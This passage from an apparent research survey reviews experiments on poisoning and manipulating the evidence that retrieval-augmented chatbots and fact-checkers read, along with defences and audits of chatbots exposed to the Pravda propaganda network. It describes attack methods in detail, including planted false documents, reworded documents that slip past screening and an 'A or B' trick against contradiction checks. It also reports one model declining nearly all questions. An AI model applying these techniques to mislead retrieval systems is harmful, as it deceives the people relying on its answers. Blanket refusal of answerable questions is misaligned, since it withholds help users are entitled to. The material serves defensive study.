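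STEEL was by far the best method against instructions. The direct method was almost useless against three instructions but did better than STEEL against altered documents. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one PoisonedRAG-style document, RAFTS came first. No method was best throughout, probably because each guards against a different kind of error. STEEL keeps its final decision separate from the raw documents, so an instruction is less likely to reach it, but this separation can't reveal a changed number. SAFE checks every part of a claim against the same contaminated documents. RAFTS has to write the best argument for each side, and one false document can supply most of an argument for the wrong side.

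Even on clean evidence, the best combination was right only 53.9% of the time, because a model that answers "mostly false" when the label is "false" scores nothing. A large fall in exact accuracy can therefore mean that verdicts shifted slightly rather than reversed. Wang and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for near misses. For RAFTS with GPT-5.4, one altered document reduced this score from 82.5 to 61.4, while exact accuracy fell much further, from 51.7% to 9.2%. An answer of "half true" earns 50 points when the claim is simply true or false, so many of the verdicts had probably moved towards the middle. With STEEL and three altered documents, the score fell from 84.7 to 30.1, which is hard to explain without many outright reversals.

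The software that collected the evidence also split some claims into simpler statements, and models were more accurate on the 355 labeled statements this produced. SAFE with GPT-5.4 got 77.7% of them right on clean evidence, 48.7% with one altered document and 24.2% with three, so the difficult labels do not fully explain the drop in accuracy. However, the model received the altered documents directly in the experiment, while a real contributor would first have to get them retrieved.

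### Refusing to answer

The GPE scores also can't distinguish a deceived model from a cautious one. If a claim is false and the model answers "uncertain" because its documents look suspicious, it gets no credit under either measure.

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, ran five poisoning attacks on six models, using questions from two standard collections, and counted refusals, planted answers and other answers separately. They did this before turning to their main aim, which was to trace a wrong answer back to the exact words that caused it. The ranges below cover all five attacks and both collections.

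| Model | Declined to answer | Gave a planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | 0–3% | 51–95% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0–5% | 52–93% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0–12% | 50–92% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 8–55% | 40–86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21–49% | 32–57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88–97% | 3–10% |

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of attack. GPT-5 mini almost always declined to answer, so it rarely repeated the false answer, but at most 2% of its responses were correct. Whether this counts as robustness depends on what the contributor wants. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product gains nothing from a refusal, but a tanker owner who wants to hide where the ship loaded gains almost as much from "I don't know" as from a false answer. Cui and Liu cite earlier work in which a single planted document reliably made a system refuse a targeted question.

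The experiment has no comparison with clean documents, so GPT-5 mini might have declined many of these questions even without an attack. The results also do not show that newer models are generally safer. In the GPE experiment, a single altered document greatly reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5 mini, with every method.

### One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence

Sometimes the right answer is that the evidence conflicts. If a model instead reports only the side that seems stronger, a contributor can change the verdict by shifting the balance slightly. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how often models report only one side when nobody has contaminated the evidence.

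The test used 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, that annotators had labelled "conflicting" rather than "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Each model read the evidence that the annotators had collected, which covered both sides. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

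The panel decided by majority vote and gave one-sided verdicts on 18.7% of the 150 claims. Four newer models, tested individually, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. The prompts in these tests included an explanation of when to answer "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and three examples. Xu also tried a neutral version that only named and briefly described the four labels.

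| Model | One-sided, detailed instructions | One-sided, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

The neutral figures are probably closer to ordinary use, because few people who ask a chatbot a question explain how to handle conflicting evidence.

Two of the four models could often identify the conflict in the evidence when asked about it directly. In a new conversation, Xu asked each model whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Where a one-sided verdict had been correct, they reported both sides in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases respectively, so they were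 not simply agreeing with the question. The check was unreliable for the other two models, which often missed conflicts they had reported earlier. Even for the first two, it does not show that they had found the conflict while reaching their verdicts.

Asking models to list the evidence on each side before deciding helped three of the four. For GPT-5.6 Terra, much of the gain came from answering "conflicting" more often. It gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims, but wrongly answered "conflicting" on 11 more of the 100 claims whose evidence supported only one side. Voting among models can make verdicts worse. In 13 of the 27 one-sided panel verdicts with complete votes, two models outvoted a third that had not taken a side.

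The main doubt is whether the dataset's labels are correct. Xu planned an independent human review but did not complete it. In a trial with 20 claims, one reviewer marked three as genuinely conflicting and the other marked two, with no overlap. If people can't agree on which cases are conflicting, some of the models' one-sided verdicts may be reasonable. The rates measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, so the true error rate could be noticeably lower.

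The models also took sides at roughly similar rates when the dataset's label was "not enough evidence", so the problem extends beyond conflicting evidence. In a second test, which paired Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, gpt-oss-120b went from the worst of the four models to the best, with 24% one-sided verdicts. Some of those edits were probably just updates, and siding with the newer version is right in those cases.

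GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 are fairly recent, but developers have released stronger models since. Xu also turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning. The results may overstate the problem for the best current systems, though the difference in results between the two sets of instructions suggests that the operator's instructions matter a lot.

### When every document is true

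The evidence in Xu's test was genuine, but no interested party had selected it. Experiments with true evidence chosen to mislead appear to be much rarer than experiments with planted falsehoods. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on the evidence that fact-checking systems use. Its categories are writing or rewriting misleading evidence, adding malicious documents to a database, and manipulating what the system retrieves. It also mentions an attack that misleads fake-news detectors with real user comments, which is closer to selecting genuine evidence.

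*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Atanasova and colleagues removed sentences or phrases from genuine evidence and tested whether models could tell that the remainder was no longer sufficient. The models noticed missing dates most easily and missing adverbial phrases least easily. A dishonest editor could exploit this weakness, because deleting a word like "rarely" can reverse the meaning of a sentence without leaving an obvious gap. These models were much simpler than current ones.

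Hu, He and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. For each of 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter, they had language models build a misleading set of posts. The first model assembled true fragments around the rumour, the second arranged them into a sequence of posts, and the third compared the posts with the source records and asked for revisions. No post presented the rumour as an established fact. Another model then read the posts, reported what it concluded had happened, and only afterwards judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

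One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first person killed in the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris. The posts said he was there when the attack began and later reported his death. Both statements could be true whether he died first or last, so they are weak evidence that he died first. The model accepted the rumour anyway, after reporting a confidence of 0.92 in its reading of the posts.

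Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The average was 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for open-weight models. Checking the answers helped little. A majority vote among five runs still accepted 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the group of models, and an additional model that reviewed the posts and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. All five runs used the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

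These are high rates, but they don't measure the effect of selection alone. The attacking models also rewrote and ordered the material, which seems to have mattered a great deal. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance, against 26.8% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt. Some posts also came close to stating the rumour. For the claim that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, the draft said that reports had mentioned a conversion. The dataset labels these claims as rumours, but some may be true. The experiment therefore shows that models accept claims that the posts don't establish, but not how often the accepted claims are false.

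Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that flags a set of posts when the set strongly promotes a claim but no single post directly supports it. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading sets and 4.4% of ordinary reporting about the same events. Giving the models the monitor's result improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But when the researchers used the same procedure to promote claims that were not rumours, the monitor found direct support in only 38.8% of the sets. Because it does not combine posts, it can't identify a sound conclusion that depends on two of them together.

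A different experiment suggests that a one-sided search may do less harm than a deliberately constructed story. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a fact-checking system in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes an imaginary article about a claim and then searches for real documents that resemble it. They told the model to write an article that supported the claim, refuted it or was balanced. On average, only 42% of the documents found by the supporting or refuting search for a claim appeared in both, yet the final verdicts changed little. Every search may still have found the important documents on both sides. The experiment did not test what happens when a contributor withholds a document, which removes it from every search.

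A cleaner test of withholding would compare a model's verdict on a set of unedited documents with its verdict on the same set without the documents that hurt one party. This would separate the effect of missing evidence from the effect of persuasive writing.

### Language models playing disclosure games

Another approach is to have models play the kind of game economists use to study disclosure. In Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein's *Verification Required* (2026), one model, the sender, is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It writes a message to a second model, the receiver, and can state, distort or omit each fact. Half of the facts can be checked, but checks cost money and the receiver can make only a few. The receiver then estimates all the facts. The sender gains if some of the estimates are too favourable, loses a little for each fact it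 states, and is penalised if the receiver catches it in a lie.

Five models played both sender and receiver, with 90 rounds for each pairing in each size of game. In the 24-fact game, the senders omitted between 50% and 77% of the facts, weighted by how much each fact mattered to the sender. In the 12-fact game, the receivers somewhat lowered their estimates of omitted facts. In the 24-fact game, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini made almost no correction on average, although the senders omitted more than in the 12-fact game.

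A correction of about zero treats an omitted fact as no worse than average, and this mistake makes withholding profitable. Human receivers in the experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin made a similar mistake. Full scepticism would also have been wrong here, because stating a fact costs money and an honest sender may omit a good one to save it. The sender also wants the receiver to estimate some facts accurately. A model could be good at persuading but bad at resisting persuasion, as with Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the best senders and the second-worst receiver.

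Mahmud and colleagues also changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing and claims were free, the sender lied and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule, so at least for this pair, the omissions did less damage than the lies.

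## Experiments on weighting evidence by source and common origin

Unlike the receiver in one of the disclosure games, a system that reads the web can rarely check every stated fact. But it can weight a report by its source's reputation, by an authenticated history of the item, or by its independence from other reports.

### What reputation, signatures and independence can certify

Intelligence staff in NATO countries grade each report twice. A letter from A to F rates the source, where E means known to be unreliable and F means nobody can judge its reliability. A number from 1 to 6 rates the information, where 1 means other sources confirm it. An improbable story from a usually reliable source gets B5. A good letter reflects the source's past performance and can't show that the source is honest this time. A 1 means little unless the confirming sources are independent, and the agencies that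 relied on Curveball thought they had several independent sources.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web and used them to automatically score the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. The score depended on how many of a page's facts seemed to be correct rather than on how many other pages linked to it. Their model separately estimated how often the extraction software had misread a page, so that the software's mistakes would not lower the page's score. A high score shows that a page is usually right about things the system can compare with other pages. A company could get a high score by publishing accurate opening hours and product dimensions, then use it to make a false safety claim more credible, like the tanker owner in the truth discovery example.

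In 2009, Dong and two co-authors also published a method that detects dependence between sources by looking for shared mistakes. Suppose two websites are each right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If they work independently, they give the same right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. If one copies everything from the other, the figures are 80% and 20%. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25, while a shared mistake multiplies them by 50. Shared mistakes are strong evidence of a common origin, but the system has to identify which answers are mistakes. If most sources repeat a lie, the system may treat it as a right answer.

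With signed content credentials, a newspaper or camera attaches a record of who issued a file and how it was edited, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone can then check that the file has not changed since. This could help against altered copies of genuine documents, which did the most damage in the GPE experiment, if readers notice when a signature is missing or invalid. But a signature shows who issued an item, not whether it is true or complete. The tanker Skipper, for example, could have signed its false positions. As long as most honest pages are unsigned, a missing signature also proves very little.

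Even a full record of where reports came from doesn't settle how much they should count because, as Bara points out, it has to be combined with assumptions about how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. When the same language model read one document several times, the errors in its readings had a correlation of about 0.72, so further readings added only a little. Guessing the origins from the text worked badly. A program that grouped similar reports changed its estimate of the number of origins by 1.4 on average when only the presentation changed, but by just 0.04 when the true number quadrupled.

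### Which sources language models prefer

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which sources models favour when two claims are equally plausible. The researchers showed 13 freely available models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a birth date. The researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each version, first without sources and then with each table attributed to an invented source. If naming a government registry for one date and a social media user for the other raises the probability of the registry's date from 50% to 65%, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

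Eleven of the 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, governments ranked first and newspapers second. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, though followers are easy to buy.

Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways. The table shows how far the models' preference moved on average, compared with a single social media table.

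| Presentation of the social media claim | Shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| Same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

All the models preferred the social media claim when its table appeared twice, but they still preferred the government's claim when a single table was attributed to two social media users. A sensible reader would do roughly the opposite, because another user might be a second witness, whereas repeating the same user's table adds no evidence.

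The effect of repetition also seems to depend on the task. The three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was among the models that Schuster and colleagues could sway by repeating one user's table. But it accepted no false claims in the experiment by Metales and colleagues when all three copies came from one outlet. Metales and colleagues asked whether a single claim was true, while Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two versions.

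Instructing the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition helped somewhat, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better, although the researchers tried it on only one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They gave a copy of the model conflicts in which one table was repeated, and trained it to match the unchanged model's answers to the same conflicts without the repetition.

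Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when the choice was between a government source and no named source. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. The training examples had involved only newspapers and private individuals, so the model had learned something more general than a rule about those kinds of source. But it had learned to keep its original preferences whether or not they were right.

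### Recognising a better source without using it

A model can identify the more reliable source and still not give its reports more weight. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two track records and measured how much the models' choices changed. A separate test varied whether the reports traced back to different original records or to the same one. The table gives results for six of the models on the most tightly controlled scenarios.

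| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the track records, in points | Effect of separate origins, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no information, so the best choice is always to follow the other source. GPT-6 Sol did this. The same habit would probably make it easy to mislead for a source that had built its track record on questions in which it had no stake, though Zhang and colleagues did not test such a source. GPT-5.4 largely ignored track records but responded strongly to separate origins. But the results in the last column depend on the set-up. In another test, where two messengers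 carried either one record or two, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 42 points.

The researchers also tested ways to get three Qwen models to use the information they had about each source. Restating that information raised the effect of track records by 25 points in one 27-billion-parameter model and 9 in the other. Arranging it in a ledger added little. Adding a rule for weighing it raised the effect by a further 39 and 47 points respectively, to about 65 in both. The third model, with nine billion parameters, hardly used track records under any of these treatments. Some models therefore need to be told how to use provenance as well as given it, and others may not use it even then.

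### Telling a model that reports share a source

Metales and colleagues took the three copies that had persuaded their models and added a note warning that all the reports were reprints of one agency story and counted as one source. In another version, they gave no instruction and only added a table that listed the same original story beside every report. The figures below are the shares of false claims that each model accepted.

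| Model | Three copies | With the note | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 0% | 1% |

The note worked fully only on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, and it made that model too skeptical. Three reprints of one story should count for about as much as a single report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims and also rejected the true claims about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the story. A party that wanted to suppress a true report could exploit this by having the report labelled as a reprint.

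A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. Famous names did not raise it either. phi4 accepted 90% of the false claims when identical reports carried the names of invented outlets, but only 55% when they carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, perhaps because identical text from three rivals looked suspicious. This does not contradict the ranking Schuster and colleagues found, since they compared institutions with individuals rather than well-known outlets with unknown ones.

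Newer models can follow an instruction to count each source once, but that rule is too strict when a source's reports err independently. To measure the resulting error, Shao and colleagues gave four models three reports from each of two sources on a yes-or-no question. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. Suppose all six reports say yes and the starting probability of yes is 50%. If each source is repeating itself, the correct probability is about 78%. If all six reports err independently, it is about 98%, but counting each source once would still give 78%.

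The prompts specified how strongly the reports depended on one another, so the correct probability was known in every case. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. Their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, a typical shift of about 21 percentage points. Following the instruction would increase the error of a previously correct model by almost exactly the same amount. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. An operator who checks only that a model obeys the instruction therefore can't tell whether it helps.

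### Keeping one report from each chain

Since a note about copies has no effect on some models, Metales and colleagues also tried removing the copies from the input. Their filter groups linked reports into chains and gives the model only the earliest report from each. Their text-matching program can't link reworded articles, so they added a test that compares names, dates, figures and quotations. If fewer than 40% of these items in a later article are new, the filter treats the article as a copy. For example, if 15 of an article's 20 items appear in an earlier article, only 25% are new, so the filter adds it to the earlier article's chain.

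This test detected 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 invented details to make an article look like fresh reporting. It wrongly linked one of 100 pairs of independent articles about the same event. The researchers tested the whole filter by inserting true and false claims into real news articles and having two models decide which claims to accept.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, filtered | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, filtered |
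|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reprinted | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The result for reprints overstates how well the filter works, because the researchers used the same text-matching program to find the groups of reprinted articles for this test. The results for reworded articles don't have this problem. With the filter, phi4 accepted slightly fewer true claims, but Llama 3.2 accepted considerably fewer, because it had accepted many of them only when they were repeated. In a simulation with four models, the filter reduced acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, since that model usually accepted a claim after a single report.

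A copy that the filter misses looks like a second source. If the filter catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are independent, at least one of ten copies will get through 57% of the time, so an attacker gains by sending more. In the researchers' tests, the misses were concentrated in a few stories. At least one rewrite got through for 15% of the stories, compared with the 46% expected if misses were independent.

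The larger weakness is in handling ordinary journalism. Reporters who rewrite a press release or an agency story usually add a few names and figures, and the test recognised only 17% of the 63 real pairs that came from the same source. Metales and colleagues note that this error favours the attacker. A company can send out a press release without disguising anything, and the filter may count each newspaper's version as a separate confirmation.

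Colluding sources defeat the filter completely, since they don't copy each other. Requiring two chains, with no model to judge the claim, made this worse, accepting 99% of the colluding lies and only half of the true claims, since many true stories begin with one outlet. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text to who owns each outlet, when each article appeared and which errors they share. This might reveal a hidden connection, though sources with separate owners and a common interest could still pass.

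A system can itself also create false agreement by giving several agents the same evidence. Hu and colleagues found that their agents kept accepting rumours even after a vote. They suggest that summaries record which items support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. A later agent could then detect when five similar conclusions all rest on one unsupported guess.

### Defences for systems that retrieve documents

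When a model reads all its retrieved documents together, one bad document can change how it treats the rest. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), prevents this by having the model answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately. In one version, a program counts the keywords in these answers and discards the rare ones, and the model writes a final answer from the rest. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so a bad passage has limited influence whatever it contains.

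For some questions, RobustRAG makes it possible to prove that no attack within a given limit can produce a wrong answer. On a set of questions about the news, it was right 71% of the time without an attack and provably right 38% of the time under any attack within the limit, even by attackers who know the whole method. Most of the tests assumed a small number of bad passages, such as one in ten. Honest passages that contain the answer also have to outnumber the malicious ones, which may not be true for an obscure company or a disputed cargo.

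The remaining questions have no such guarantee. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a defence of this type against an attack that plants a single document. The defence made the attack less successful, but the attack still worked in a sizeable minority of cases. The test reused documents written for an undefended system, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

RobustRAG ignores search rankings because attackers can manipulate them. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on RobustRAG, argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that a high rank is useful evidence of reliability because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. As in RobustRAG, the model answers from each document separately. Another program then marks which answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't. If two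 sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

For 50 documents, the system first draws 20 random samples of two documents each and compares the answers each sample produces. A document's chance of being drawn falls by 10% with each step down the ranking, so the top document gets about 10% of the draws and the last one about 0.06%. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small model, on questions about the news when one document contained instructions to give a false answer.

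| Method | No attack | Bad document ranked 1st | Ranked 25th | Ranked 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67% | 41% | 20% | 9% |
| RobustRAG | 51% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 72% | 54% | 68% | 72% |

Without a defence, the lowest-ranked document did the most harm, probably because this model gives more weight to the end of its input. ReliabilityRAG reversed the order, so that the lowest-ranked document did the least harm. It was also more accurate than RobustRAG when there was no attack, which matters because most questions are not attacked.

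Shen and colleagues also tested an attack on their own contradiction check. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the planted text makes the model answer "A or B", which rarely counts as contradicting A. With the planted document ranked first, it passed the filter for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it read the remaining documents together. This is encouraging, but it was only one attack, and some contributors would be satisfied with "A or B", such as a small manufacturer that might only want to be mentioned next to the market leader.

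*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates how reliable each source is and uses those estimates, rather than rank, to weight a vote among the sources' answers. This beats a plain majority vote when the estimates are good, so an attacker would have reason to target them.

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure against an adaptive attacker. It combined three defences. A program screened documents as they entered the database, another re-ranked the retrieved documents by provenance and other signs of trust, and three models from different companies compared their answers. Together, these defences reduced the success rate of attacks using the original PoisonedRAG documents from 79% to 1%.

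The researchers then removed the exact wording of the question from the start of the planted documents and gave them plausible titles, but left the false text unchanged. All 500 documents they tested passed the screening. The attack now succeeded 62% of the time with all three defences, compared with 56% with none. On another set of questions, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defences and 86% without them.

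Using models from three companies did not help much because all three were given the same documents. Their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale up to 1 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from isolating the documents, as RobustRAG does, rather than from using different models. In one collection, re-ranking and voting began to fail when planted documents made up about 21% of those retrieved, although the researchers had expected these defences to work as long as the share stayed below half.

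A low rate of successful attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. The defences prevented some attacks, but they also introduced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared without them. The best-ranked defence could change with the measure used, for instance if the measure separated answers that endorsed the false claim from those that only mentioned it.

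### Captured outlets and unknown witnesses

The more weight a system gives to trusted outlets, the more an interested party gains by buying, lobbying or hacking one. In the tests of ReliabilityRAG, a malicious page survived the filter for 61.4% of questions when ranked first and 0.8% when ranked 50th. The same weights also work against honest people who are unknown. With the weights described above, an honest page in last place has only about a 2% chance of being drawn, even if its author is the only witness.

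Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that institutions can be captured and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view. They therefore describe the models' preferences without recommending a ranking. Their fine-tuning would preserve a model's preference for a government over repeated social media posts even when the government was the one lying.

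Even a small chance of capture can greatly reduce the value of a trusted source. Suppose an outlet reports a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9. If there is also a 10% chance that an interested party controls the outlet on this subject and would publish the claim regardless, the probabilities become 91% and 19%, and the ratio falls to 4.8. The same chance of capture would reduce a much more accurate outlet's ratio from 99 to about 9. With a 10% chance of capture, no outlet's report can have a ratio above 10, however good its record is.

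Shen and colleagues argue that search rankings are difficult to capture. This is probably right for a small company trying to reach the top of a competitive search. It is less convincing for a government or a large company, or for an obscure question on which few pages compete. The reward for reaching the top also grows as more systems rely on rankings.

An operator can also make the weights fall more gradually with rank. When Shen and colleagues did this, their method did slightly better against a bad document in first place and slightly worse against bad documents ranked 25th and 50th. The change limits what an attacker gains by capturing one outlet but gives more influence to pages that are easier to create, so the operator has to judge which kind of attack is more likely.

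A more promising approach is to weight each source differently depending on the subject. A shipping company may be an excellent source on when its vessels arrive and a poor one on whether they carried sanctioned oil. A single reputation score hides this difference. A system could give a source less weight on questions in which that source has a stake, and still use the rest of its reporting. This requires knowing which sources have a stake, and a captured outlet will usually conceal its own.

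The NATO scale separates sources known to be unreliable (E) from those whose reliability cannot be judged (F), a distinction that is lost if a system gives both the same low score. The system could instead treat a report from an unknown source as a reason to look for other evidence. If a harbour worker with no history reports that a tanker loaded at a sanctioned port, the report alone might not change the assessment much, but it could justify buying a satellite image of the port on that day. Checks cost money, though, and an attacker who can send thousands of false leads could use up the budget before anyone reached the true one.

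## Audits of public chatbots exposed to state propaganda and marketing

A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Auditors have repeatedly asked public chatbots about false claims from this network and others like it, and their reported failure rates range from 5% to more than 50%. These audits test the products people use, but the auditors don't control which sources a chatbot uses. This makes the cause of a wrong answer much harder to identify than in experiments where researchers give a model contaminated documents.

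### The Pravda network

In February 2024 Viginum, the French government department that counters foreign digital interference, exposed 193 websites that pushed pro-Kremlin stories across Europe. The operation is based in Crimea, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. BB.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026) reports that the network has 370 sites, 286 of which were active in April 2026. The sites copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin bloggers and translate it in bulk, and do no original reporting.

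According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, believes that the network aims to influence what chatbots say rather than to sway people directly. Researchers call this LLM grooming. Showing that it works would require evidence that the operators intend it, that their articles reach the chatbots, and that the answers change as a result.

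The evidence that the Pravda network is meant to manipulate chatbots is mostly indirect. Its enormous output fits NewsGuard's explanation, but it would also fit an operator who wanted to impress funders. Reporters for Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* wrote to Pravda's editorial office, posing as a Tallinn resident willing to spread propaganda. They got no reply and took this as further evidence that the network exists mainly to manipulate chatbots. An automated site with no interest in chatbots would probably have ignored the message too, so the silence is almost no evidence of intent.

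Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 unsigned reports in two days. The advertising firm that created it received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. *The Guardian* reported that the aim was to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The payments are strong evidence that someone wanted influence, but they don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

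It is easier to establish whether Pravda articles reach chatbots that search the web, because some of these chatbots cite the articles. Training data are harder to check, since most developers don't publish theirs. Hershkovitz reports that material from the network has entered several language editions of Wikipedia, which developers commonly use for training. The material could plausibly enter training data this way, but an editor might delete it from Wikipedia first, or a developer might filter it out.

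### A rate of 33% and a rate of 5%

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of 5%. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. They labelled the 416 answers by hand and found that 21 supported the false claim.

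Alyukov and colleagues reused five questions from NewsGuard's audit, which allows a check on how much the choice of questions matters. Those five produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers were among them, the rate would be 13%, still far below NewsGuard's 33%. The rest of the gap must have other causes. NewsGuard also tested other chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues accuse it of counting answers as false when they mentioned a claim only to label it disinformation. They also complain that it published neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules.

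Timing may explain some of the gap. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the company tests claims in the month they are spreading, and chatbots start to cite corrections once these appear. A later audit of the same claim will tend to find fewer errors, and both results can be right.

Alyukov and colleagues also counted citations of Pravda sites, which appeared in 34 answers, or 8%. Only four of those answers used the citation to support the false claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. Of the 21 answers that endorsed a false claim, 17 did not use a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, while Copilot supplied nearly all the citations. An auditor who counted only citations would have wrongly identified Copilot as the chatbot most likely to mislead people.

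Citations can still do some harm. About ten answers presented a Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which may be enough for a government that only wants to create doubt. The citations were also more concentrated than the 8% average suggests. If all 34 came from Copilot, it cited the network in 43% of its answers to the ten narrowest questions.

### When nobody else has covered the subject

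The citations followed a clear pattern.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five specific claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five very specific claims matched to Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

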